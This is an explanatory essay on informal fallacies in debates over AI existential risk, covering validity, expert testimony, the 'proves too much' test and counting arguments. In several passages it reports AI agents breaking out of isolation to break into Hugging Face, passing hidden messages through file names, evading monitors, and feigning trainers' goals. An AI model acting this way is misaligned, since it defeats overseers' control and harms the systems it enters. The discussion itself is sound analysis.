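# Common Informal Fallacies in Debates About Advanced AI Risk

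## The dispute over AI risk and what makes an argument fallacious

Some researchers and philosophers have argued for decades that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their main worry is that an AI system too powerful for people to stop could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Critics answer that the case is speculation, or that engineers can manage this danger as they have managed others. Each side regularly accuses the other of fallacies, and judging those accusations requires some knowledge of the arguments and of what a fallacy is.

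By late 2026 the dispute had spread well beyond specialists. In July a swarm of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the journalist Jesse Singal recounts in *Will AI Kill You?* In September Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to The Tribune's *TechTonic*. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), a sceptic, cites the blogger Scott Alexander's figures of between one in five and one in three in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense" in Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than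 half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models, though a person can want that without any particular view about extinction.

### The basic case, and where sceptics reject it

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a short version of the argument for catastrophe to look for weaknesses in it. The paraphrase below states the assumption that such systems will exist as a separate premise.

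1. Developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. Those systems will probably be goal-directed: they will act so as to bring about particular outcomes.
3. The outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe.
4. Systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future, and people will be unable to correct them in time.

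The conclusion is that the future will very probably go badly.

Doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive often concern self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that improves itself, which could make superintelligence arrive much sooner. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* grants this but describes self-improvement as a research goal that isn't guaranteed to succeed. This objection is mostly about timing, so it weakens the claim that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years much more than the claim that it will arrive within a century.

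Grace gives several reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed. A system that can take an objective and work out the steps saves its owner the planning, so there is an economic incentive to build one. Training may also produce goal-seeking systems unintentionally, and a system with some goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. But "goal-directed" covers very different systems. A utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, has reason to control anything that might affect the score. A thermostat also brings about an outcome, but it does not seek wider control. Grace describes systems between these extremes that could reliably tidy a house without ever searching for new and strange ways to keep it tidy. Buyers might well prefer these, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance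 the company's success by unforeseen means.

The premise about bad goals rests on two claims: many goals, if a system pursues them without limit, give it reason to gather resources that people need, and nobody has a reliable procedure for putting a chosen goal into a powerful system. Grace objects that these claims don't establish how far a system's goals must be from ours to cause a catastrophe. People's values differ too, and a future shaped by somebody else's values need not be a catastrophe. The argument therefore has to show that an AI system's goals will be too far off, not just imperfect, and nobody knows how far that is. A goal with a short time horizon may also give a system little reason to gather resources. For example, a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game should not spend the time amassing resources to invest in better chess-playing.

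Loss of control could happen quickly, if a system reaches overwhelming ability in technology or strategy, or slowly, if AI systems gradually accumulate power because they are better than people at getting it. Huang's reply, as Financial Express reports it, is that AI failures are an engineering problem and that people can manage them safely. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes a more specific obstacle. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. They added that this could change if armed forces bring AI into the chain of decision or if AI gains unauthorised access. The July break-in supports the concern about loss of control, since OpenAI's agents got past its controls and, as Singal notes, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face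 got in touch. But holding power against people who are trying to take it back would be much harder than entering a website.

### Validity, soundness and the steps nobody states

In logic, an argument is a set of statements, the premises, that someone offers in support of another, the conclusion. An implicit premise is one the argument needs but its author does not state. For example, someone might argue that the next generation of agents will be dangerous because the current one broke out of its test environment. The implicit premise is that the next generation will share whatever traits let this one break out.

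In a deductive argument, the premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion. The argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that is valid but unsound: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold can travel through time, and so every toaster can travel through time. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so it is a mistake (known as the fallacy fallacy) to conclude that a claim is false because one argument for it is bad.

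Grace's version of the basic case is not deductive. It uses words like "likely" and "probably" throughout, so its premises, if true, would support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Removing these hedges would make it easier to turn into a valid argument, but the premises would be much harder to defend, such as "superintelligent systems are certain to have ruinous goals". Most arguments on either side of this debate are also non-deductive. The logicians Johnson and Blair proposed a different standard for such arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* summarises: the premises should be acceptable to the audience, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Sufficiency is a matter of degree, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

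### Formal and informal fallacies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's working definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems better than it really is. In a formal fallacy, the fault lies in the logical form, so a reader can spot it without knowing the subject. Suppose someone argues that if a model is misaligned, it will sometimes evade its monitors, and that since this model evaded its monitors, it is misaligned. This argument has the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", which logicians call affirming the consequent. The form is invalid whatever P and Q stand for. In this example, the model might have evaded its monitors because the monitoring software had a bug.

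An informal fallacy is an error of reasoning that lies in an argument's content or context, not in its logical form. For example, "Every agent in this group passed its safety test, so the group is safe" is a fallacy of composition, the mistaken transfer of a property from the parts to the whole. Many arguments with the same form are harmless, such as "Every part of this machine is steel, so the machine is steel." The argument about safety fails because agents may do together what none of them would do alone, so spotting the error requires some knowledge of agents. The argument also has an implicit premise, that a group is safe whenever every agent in it has passed its safety test. Stating that premise makes the argument valid and reveals the error, because the premise is false as a general rule.

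### Walton's critical questions

If content and context determine whether an argument is fallacious, the same pattern of argument can be fallacious in one case and reasonable in another. The logician Douglas Walton built a theory of fallacies around this point. He described common patterns of everyday reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and gave each a set of critical questions for testing particular uses of it. Arguments that fit a scheme are defeasible, meaning that they create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, which further information can overturn.

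Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, applies the method to the appeal to expert opinion, which logic textbooks traditionally treated as a fallacy. The scheme has two premises. A source E is an expert in a subject that contains the claim A, and E asserts that A is true. The conclusion is that A is true. Six questions go with it:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source?
- Field: is E an expert in the field to which A belongs?
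- Opinion: what did E assert that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts assert?
- Backup evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence?

When an argument relies on an expert's view, who bears the burden of proof depends on what the critic asks. Asking what evidence supports the view is enough to suspend the argument until its proponent provides some. But a critic who suggests that the expert is unreliable must support that suggestion, and the proponent can keep relying on the argument until the critic does.

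Hubinger's estimate is good evidence that a well-placed person takes the danger seriously, but rather weak support for the conclusion that the chance of extinction really is above 10 per cent. Hubinger has relevant expertise from working at a company that builds the systems in question. However, the forecast also depends on how governments, armies and rival companies will behave over the next ten years, which knowledge of the models does not cover. Other prominent figures disagree with one another. When the BBC asked the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton about a figure above 10 per cent, he seemed to find it not unreasonable, according to a cautious paraphrase in Financial Express, while Huang sees "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. Hinton was reacting to an interviewer's number, though, not making a forecast, and Huang's claim covers a much shorter period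 than Hubinger's decade. As for the evidence behind the estimates, Big Technology regards all such percentages as guesswork that looks like mathematics.

The same scheme gives much stronger support to a narrower claim. METR, an organisation that investigates AI incidents, examined the July break-in and reported that the agents had used file names to send one another messages. This claim falls within METR's field, and the file names are themselves the evidence. Singal points out that OpenAI sharply limited METR's access, which gives reason to suspect that the account is incomplete but little reason to doubt that the messages existed.

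### The Fallacy Fork

Some philosophers think the practice of naming fallacies does more harm than good. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) present this objection as a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy, as a deductive inference that fails, picks out clear errors that hardly anyone commits outside textbooks, but a definition loose enough to cover what people really say will also cover many reasonable arguments.

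Boudry and colleagues' first example is the inference from "B came after A" to "A caused B". It is deductively invalid, but even a committed homeopath does not claim that one recovery after one pill is a deductive proof. People mean something closer to this: B followed A, A could plausibly cause B, so A is probably the cause. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom and suspects the mushroom is reasoning this way, and sensibly. Boudry and colleagues find the same pattern in attacks on a speaker's character, arguments from missing evidence and arguments from the origin of a belief.

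Even an argument that has the form of a formal fallacy can be reasonable. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay for general readers in Persuasion, Boudry observes that affirming the consequent is often just an inference to the best explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it probably rained. A researcher who sees a model evade its monitors and concludes that it is probably misaligned may be reasoning in the same way. The strength of that inference depends on how often well-behaved models are also flagged for evading their monitors.

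In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) describes a practical problem with fallacy labels. Students asked to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates began to see them everywhere, used labels instead of answering arguments, and were mostly wrong on closer inspection, so Boudry dropped the exercise. This is one teacher's experience, but it seems plausible given how people argue about AI online.

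It is less clear how much follows from the fork. In a reply to Boudry, The NESS (2017), a sceptics' society, accepted that the fork exists but denied that it makes fallacies useless in practice. The fork shows that fitting a pattern is not enough to condemn an argument, but a particular argument may still deserve condemnation. The homeopath's inference is still bad because, as Boudry and colleagues point out, homeopathic dilutions have no plausible means of curing anything. They propose keeping the theory but dropping the accusation, and asking what else would have to be true for a suspect argument to work. They would also retire the word "fallacy", which seems more than the fork requires, as long as anyone who uses the word also asks that question.

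### What a fair charge has to contain

A fair charge of fallacy names the step that fails and says what would repair it, whether a further premise or a piece of evidence. If the repair is obvious and true, the argument was only incomplete, and the critic should withdraw the charge. Often nobody yet knows whether the repair is true. The critic has then found a gap and can fairly ask for evidence, but has not shown an error. The charge holds when the argument needs something false, or when its author insists on the conclusion as though there were no gap.

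Grace gives a good example of the method without using the word "fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the case for catastrophe, has argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out a single component, such as boredom, the best possible future under that description might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly. Many people take this to show that an AI system with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless world. Grace thinks the weak step is treating slightly wrong components as if one were missing entirely. For comparison, a face with no nose looks wrong at once, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose.

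To repair the argument, its defenders would need a reason to expect training to produce large errors in an AI system's values as well as small ones. Grace offers one possible reason, which is that a system might come to understand its situation and pretend to have the goals its trainers want, while its real goals could be almost anything. If training tends to produce systems like that, the conclusion has different support, and the point about noses no longer helps the sceptic. Whether training does this is a question about machine learning that researchers can investigate.

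## Proving too much: how the test works, and arguments that AI cannot be dangerous

The weak step in an argument about AI is often hard to see, because nobody yet knows how the systems will behave. One remedy is to apply the same reasoning to a subject where the answer is known. If the reasoning leads to a false conclusion there, the argument "proves too much" and gives no support to its conclusion about AI.

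### How the test works

Suppose someone argues that AI is no threat to people because people build it. The test has three steps.

1. Extract the rule. The argument moves from a feature F (people build it) to a feature G (it is no threat to people), so it relies on the rule "whatever has F has G". This rule is usually an implicit premise.
2. Find a case that clearly has F and clearly lacks G. People build nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons threaten people.
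3. Conclude that the rule fails as stated. The argument about AI needs a different rule or a further premise.

Critics often present the case as a parallel argument, one of the same form about another subject, to test the rule the first argument uses. Here the parallel argument would be "Nuclear weapons are no threat to people, because people build them."

An argument can fail this test even when its conclusion is true. The American educator Henry Coppée gave an example in an 1850 rhetoric manual. If slavery is evil because it gives masters the opportunity to beat slaves to death, then marriage and parenthood are evil too, since husbands and parents can also be violent. An opportunity for violence therefore isn't enough to condemn an institution. Slavery is still evil, and its opponents had better arguments, such as that no person may own another.

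The classic use of the test dates from the eleventh century. Anselm of Canterbury had argued that God's existence follows from a definition:

1. God is the being than which nobody can conceive a greater.
2. Anyone who understands this definition has that being in mind, so it exists at least in the mind.
3. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
4. If God existed only in the mind, one could therefore conceive something greater, namely the same being existing in reality, and that contradicts the definition.

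Anselm concluded that God exists in reality. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk, answered with a parallel argument about the greatest conceivable island. Anyone who understands the phrase has the island in mind, and a real island is greater than an imaginary one, so the island must exist. Since that is absurd, something must be wrong with Anselm's reasoning. The parallel does not show which step is wrong, and philosophers still disagree about that.

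Someone who faces a parallel like this can accept the odd result, deny that the new case has the feature F, or add a condition that separates the two cases. Nobody wanted to accept that the island exists, but people do sometimes accept such results. For example, a philosopher who argues that it is wrong to cause suffering for the sake of pleasure might agree that the argument also condemns eating factory-farmed meat. The test therefore persuades only people who already reject the parallel conclusion.

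Some later defenders of Anselm deny that the island fits the argument. They say one can always add another beach or palm tree, so "the greatest conceivable island" describes nothing, whereas qualities such as knowledge might have a maximum. Anselm himself replied by restricting the argument to a being than which nobody can conceive anything greater at all, which excludes the island because it is at best the greatest thing of its kind.

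Adding a condition to a rule helps only if there is a reason to think the condition matters. "Whatever people build is no threat to them, except weapons" avoids the nuclear example only by making an exception for weapons. "Whatever people build and test thoroughly before use is no threat to them" is better, because testing can reveal dangers. Anyone who adopts that rule must show that AI developers test their systems thoroughly, and must explain any well-tested products that turned out to be dangerous.

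One counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions. Many arguments about AI use a looser rule, such as "Large engineering projects usually finish late, so superintelligence will arrive later than its builders predict." A single project that finished early doesn't refute this rule. If 95 per cent of such projects finish late, about five in every hundred don't, and a critic who looks for one will find it. To refute the rule, the critic would need a fair sample with far more exceptions than that. A single exception can still weaken the argument if it resembles the disputed case more closely than the other projects do. For example, an earlier AI system that arrived ahead of its builders' schedule would be stronger evidence than a dam that opened early.

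### Why machines can never be larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a satire published on 1 April, applies this test to arguments against superintelligence. It gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human being, most of which copy a familiar argument about AI with "large" in place of "intelligent". Cranes and cruise ships are larger than humans, so any rule that leads to the paper's conclusion must be false.

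One of the seven arguments, about complexity, is that nobody can build a machine larger than a person because nobody understands how people become large. Biologists have no complete theory of how a single cell grows into an adult, and the human body contains tens of thousands of distinct proteins. The serious version is that engineers cannot build a machine more intelligent than people until somebody understands how brains produce intelligence. Both versions assume that people cannot build a machine that surpasses them in some quality without understanding how humans come to have that quality. This rule is false, because shipbuilders make ships larger than people without knowing how people grow.

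A sceptic can answer that size is a special case, because making something larger may take only more material, whereas a heap of computer parts does not become clever as it grows. The sceptic could therefore limit the rule to qualities that depend on intricate organisation. This limit is reasonable, but the narrower rule still has counterexamples. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. AI developers also make their models more capable by using larger networks and more data, often without knowing how the resulting models work. These examples show that a lack of understanding doesn't prove the method will stop working past the human level, though they don't show that it will keep working.

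Another of the seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. Largeness could be height, volume, weight or, as Garfinkel and colleagues suggest, the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Every machine would be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, so the phrase "larger than a human" would be empty. People often make the same complaint about "human-level intelligence". But a cruise ship is larger than a person on every measure that anyone uses, even though stranger measures exist.

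This comparison shows that a machine could surpass people across the board, but not that future AI systems are likely to. In a footnote to the satire, Garfinkel and colleagues concede that some existing systems exceed human size only "in narrow dimensions". Their example is the lamp post, which is much taller than a person but also much thinner. The existence of cruise ships gives no reason to think that future AI systems will be like them rather than like very tall lamp posts. Settling that requires evidence about whether the abilities of AI systems grow together.

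The satire also argues that belief in supersized machines is false because evolution explains it. Our ancestors had good reason to fear beings larger than themselves, who could attack them or steal their mates. The model for this argument is Pinker's 2015 claim that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) tests a similar claim, that people who fear AI are imagining a monster with their own vices, by applying the same reasoning to black holes. Star physicists draw resources away from the rest of the university, so they imagine stars that swallow everything around them, and black holes must therefore be a fantasy.

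Unlike black holes and cruise ships, a superintelligence cannot yet be observed, so the case for one relies more on people's judgement, and a bias in that judgement would matter more. Such a bias would be a reason to give their opinion less weight, but it would not show that they are wrong.

All seven arguments aim to show that supersized machines are impossible, so the satire does not count against weaker claims, such as the claim that superintelligence is a long way off. Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge this in another footnote. They write that many academics who worry about supersized machines agree that such machines are unlikely to appear soon, but think it worth preparing for distant or improbable events, as people do when they wear seat belts.

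### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

The argument about measures resumed on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, calling debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and replied in writing. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, objects that predictions of doom rest on a crude idea of intelligence as "a quantity of power" that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, to clever people, to AI and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. In Pinker's view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. An older passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* explains that Pinker rejects a single scale because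 intelligence only makes sense relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them.

Set out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Every intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others.
2. What such a system knows about the world has to come from observation and experiment.
3. If both of these are true, nobody can extrapolate from animals and people to a superintelligence.

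Pinker concludes that the extrapolation is a mistake. Premise 3 is implicit, and most of the disagreement is about how much it rules out.

Alexander replied with an open letter that calls the satire about size a parody of this argument. Size also has several dimensions, and a snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander writes that words like "bigger" are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly useful in extreme ones. In the same ordinary sense, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point such systems will be more intelligent than people.

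If premise 3 means that nothing could be more intelligent than people overall, the charge of proving too much holds. Pinker's first two premises are just as true of humans, who are good at some problems and bad at others and learned what they know by observing and experimenting, yet humans gained power over every other large animal. But premise 3 could also mean, more modestly, that nobody can predict the abilities of future systems by extrapolating from past ones. The cruise ship comparison does not refute this claim, because knowing that ships are larger than people is not enough to predict how large they will become.

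Alexander argues against the modest reading with evidence that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*, the general factor. Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that found a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. This means that one number for each model's general ability would account for most of the differences between models on tests as varied as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

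This is good evidence that better models have so far been better at nearly everything researchers measure. It is weaker evidence about abilities that have no benchmark, presumably including the ability to outwit human opponents over several years. A general factor also describes differences within a group. The factor that separates strong models from weak ones may differ from the one that separates clever people from dull ones, so it does not by itself place models and people on the same scale.

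*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, makes a related objection to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. This formula makes sense only if intelligence has a unit, as temperature has degrees, and test scores do not provide one. Alexander's argument survives this objection because the claim that AI will surpass people requires only that intelligence can be ranked from less to more.

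Steady improvement isn't enough to show that AI will reach the human level. The sequence ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on always rises but never reaches 1, and successive models could in principle improve for ever while staying below human ability. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect the ceiling to be just below human ability. The record of earlier forecasts supports this. In 2022, in a debate over models that could not add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing in such ways. In 2023 he noted that models could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and by the time of Alexander's letter an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations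 of fluid flow. A sceptic who now names a new ceiling needs a reason that would not also have justified the earlier, mistaken ones.

Alexander similarly argues that today's systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, but if they improve at everything, they should eventually surpass people even at the things they are relatively bad at. This assumes that they keep improving at everything, including the things they now do worst.

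The premise about observation and experiment is the more promising part of Pinker's argument, and it has no counterpart in the comparison with size. It rules out a machine that works everything out by reasoning alone. However, the case for catastrophe requires only a system that can take control and keep it, which may need much less knowledge than omniscience. The premise matters more to how fast a system could gain power. If a system has to wait for drug trials, factories and elections to run their course before it learns from them, its power may grow slowly enough for people to notice and respond. If it can learn most of what it needs from existing data and simulations, its power may grow too quickly for that. How much a system can learn without waiting is therefore a crux, meaning a premise that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it, and neither side can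 settle it by defining intelligence.

Pinker published a much longer answer in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awarded him a mock point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir, and asked Alexander, "Smarter at what?" The question is fair, but someone who answers it by listing dangerous abilities no longer needs the word "intelligence".

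### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

A different argument against superintelligence uses the mathematics of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered a proof that training a system on examples of human behaviour cannot feasibly create human-like intelligence. They are mainly concerned with what AI can teach cognitive scientists about the mind. But if they are right that even human-level AI is out of reach, a superintelligence that learns from human data seems out of reach too.

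The proof concerns a task that they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations together with what people did in them, and it has to produce a program that behaves in a human-like way. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*. A program that picks behaviours at random will succeed in that situation with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The learned program has to do slightly better:

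probability of human-like behaviour ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the size of the problem and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The learner may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success, δ(*n*), stays within the same limit. These requirements are very weak. If 20 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeded 3 per cent of the time would beat chance by one percentage point.

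To show that even this is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is to decide from examples of an unknown source whether some program of limited length reproduces the source perfectly or no such program does better than chance. An efficient learner would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the source would have to be one that some such program reproduces perfectly. Computer scientists have strong reasons to believe that Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so AI-by-Learning should have none either.

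The difficulty is that the theorem covers much more than human behaviour. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij describes the result as a claim about learning "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The sources in Perfect-vs-Chance can be almost anything, including sources built to hide their pattern from any efficient learner. A learner that could cope with all of them would indeed be miraculous. But an AI company needs a learner that copes with only one kind of source, human behaviour, which may be much more regular.

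This is the central objection in Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Guerzhoy argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Repairing it would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to prove something about human behaviour in particular. It would also require accounting for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. A system whose biases suit its subject can learn from far fewer examples than it would need in the worst case.

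The proof uses no fact about people except that their behaviour is a source of examples. One could therefore replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct translation from French" and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to translate better than chance, but machines learned to do so years ago. Similarly, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training a neural network with just three units is intractable in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train far larger networks. Worst-case results like these are true, but they do not show that a particular useful task is among the hard cases.

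Children are an even harder case for the argument, because they learn human behaviour largely from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has given children the right biases. That condition is sensible, but it also helps the other side, because engineers can give their systems biases too, by design or by trial and error. The sceptic would then have to show that engineers cannot find suitable ones.

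Van Rooij and colleagues have an answer to the objection that human-like systems already exist. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* describes the AI systems of the near future as "at best decoys", which resemble human minds without capturing how they work. In terms of the test, this denies that existing systems are counterexamples. Chatbots may well not think as people do, but the theorem's standard is only behaviour slightly more human-like than chance, and a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is far more human-like than a random string of words. Dismissing the chatbot as a decoy requires a stricter standard than the proof's. A better defence would be that the theorem describes how the difficulty grows as problems become larger, so success at any particular size does not contradict it. But then the theorem does not rule out any particular system either.

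Even a repaired theorem would not show that AI is safe. Chess programs beat every human player without playing much like a human, and a misaligned system would not need a human-like mind to do harm.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Perhaps the most common argument that AI cannot be dangerous is a description of how language models work:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. Something that only predicts the next word cannot reason, plan or threaten anybody.

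The conclusion is that language models cannot do these things. The first premise is roughly accurate. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast collection of writing. They then train it to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, so "prediction" only partly describes what the finished model has learned to do.

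The second premise relies on a rule such as "whatever consists only of simple operations cannot do anything sophisticated". A brain is only cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, and no single cell can reason or plan. Brains can, so the rule is false. Altman made a similar comparison four days after ChatGPT launched. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine what they have seen, and Altman answered, according to Notes from the Circus, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

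Some arguments that a system "only" does something are sound. A pocket calculator only does arithmetic, so it will not break into a bank. This argument works because the description covers everything the calculator can output, and no string of digits on its display will open a bank's systems. "Only predicts the next word" sets no such limit, because the next word could be almost anything. To continue the text "37 times 43 equals" correctly, a model has to find the product somehow, and guessing from the look of the sentence won't do it reliably. A model can also write computer commands, which take effect if someone connects it to a machine that runs them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked this way.

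The parallel with the brain in Altman's joke removes a bad reason for denying that language models think, but it does not show that they do. A sceptic can reply that brains and language models differ in many ways, since brains evolved in bodies, perceive the world directly and keep learning throughout life. The sceptic then has to explain why one of these differences would prevent a model from becoming dangerous. The lack of a body might rule out a danger that involves building factories, but it is a weak reason to rule out a cyberattack.

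A better sceptical argument would start from the danger and work backwards. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* criticises a comparison that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used, in which superintelligent machines would stand to us as we stand to gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. The essay objects that the comparison gives a vivid picture of helplessness but leaves out which of a machine's abilities would produce it, and how those abilities would become power over people who resist. A sceptic could turn this demand into an argument:

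1. To take control from people who resist, an AI system would need certain abilities, such as keeping a long plan going while opponents interfere with it and learning quickly in situations unlike anything in its training.
2. Current methods produce systems that do well on familiar tasks but lack at least one of these abilities, and improving the methods will not supply it.

Systems built by these methods would then be unable to take control, however well they write. The comparison with the brain does not refute this argument, because people clearly have those abilities.

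It also gives both sides something to investigate. Notes from the Circus points to the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a high score on a familiar task proves little, because extensive training can hide an inability to generalise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who discusses how to measure machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), likewise holds that AI does not think or reason as people do. On the other side, Alexander reports that the models that do best on ordinary tests are also better at acting independently and at long tasks. If that continues, the sceptic's second premise will become harder to defend with each new model.

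## Arguments for AI catastrophe that are said to prove too much

The same test applies to arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. These arguments also rely on general rules, and critics have checked whether those rules lead to false conclusions about neural networks, companies and ordinary technologies.

### Counting the goals an AI system could have

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because most possibilities in some space are of that kind. The version about AI goes as follows:

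1. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals.
2. Nearly all of these goals would be disastrous for people if a superintelligence pursued them to the full.
3. Nobody has a good reason to think that training favours the few harmless ones.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence will probably have a disastrous goal.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges finds such arguments throughout Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. In one piece, Yudkowsky asks readers to consider every mind that a trillion bits can specify. Gyges compares this reasoning with a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, note that hardly any would work, and conclude that no working protein could have arisen by chance. This treats evolution as a single random draw, but natural selection keeps what works and modifies it, and working proteins often resemble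 one another. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution did not have to find the second one from scratch.

Training is also selective, not a random draw. It adjusts a network in small steps, using data that people mostly wrote. The comparison therefore shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 2 alone. It is weaker against premise 3, because a selective process produces whatever it selects for, and developers select for behaviour that scores well. A system might score well because it shares the developers' aims or because it has learned what impresses them.

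### Bertrand's chords

Premise 3 only describes a lack of knowledge. Getting a probability from it requires something like the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. This seems right for a rolled die, but it gives contradictory answers when there are several ways to list the outcomes.

The standard example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw a circle of radius *r* and an equilateral triangle inside it, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

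- Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point along a radius, and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than *r*/2 from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
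- Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle of radius *r*/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads the probability evenly, but over different things. The question has no single answer until somebody says how to pick the chord.

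The proportion of disastrous goals also depends on the method of counting. If we count every goal that a long string of text could describe, hardly any are good for people, but if we count only two outcomes, "people survive" and "people do not", the proportion is one half. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that the second method would give any event a 50 per cent chance, and they conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid.

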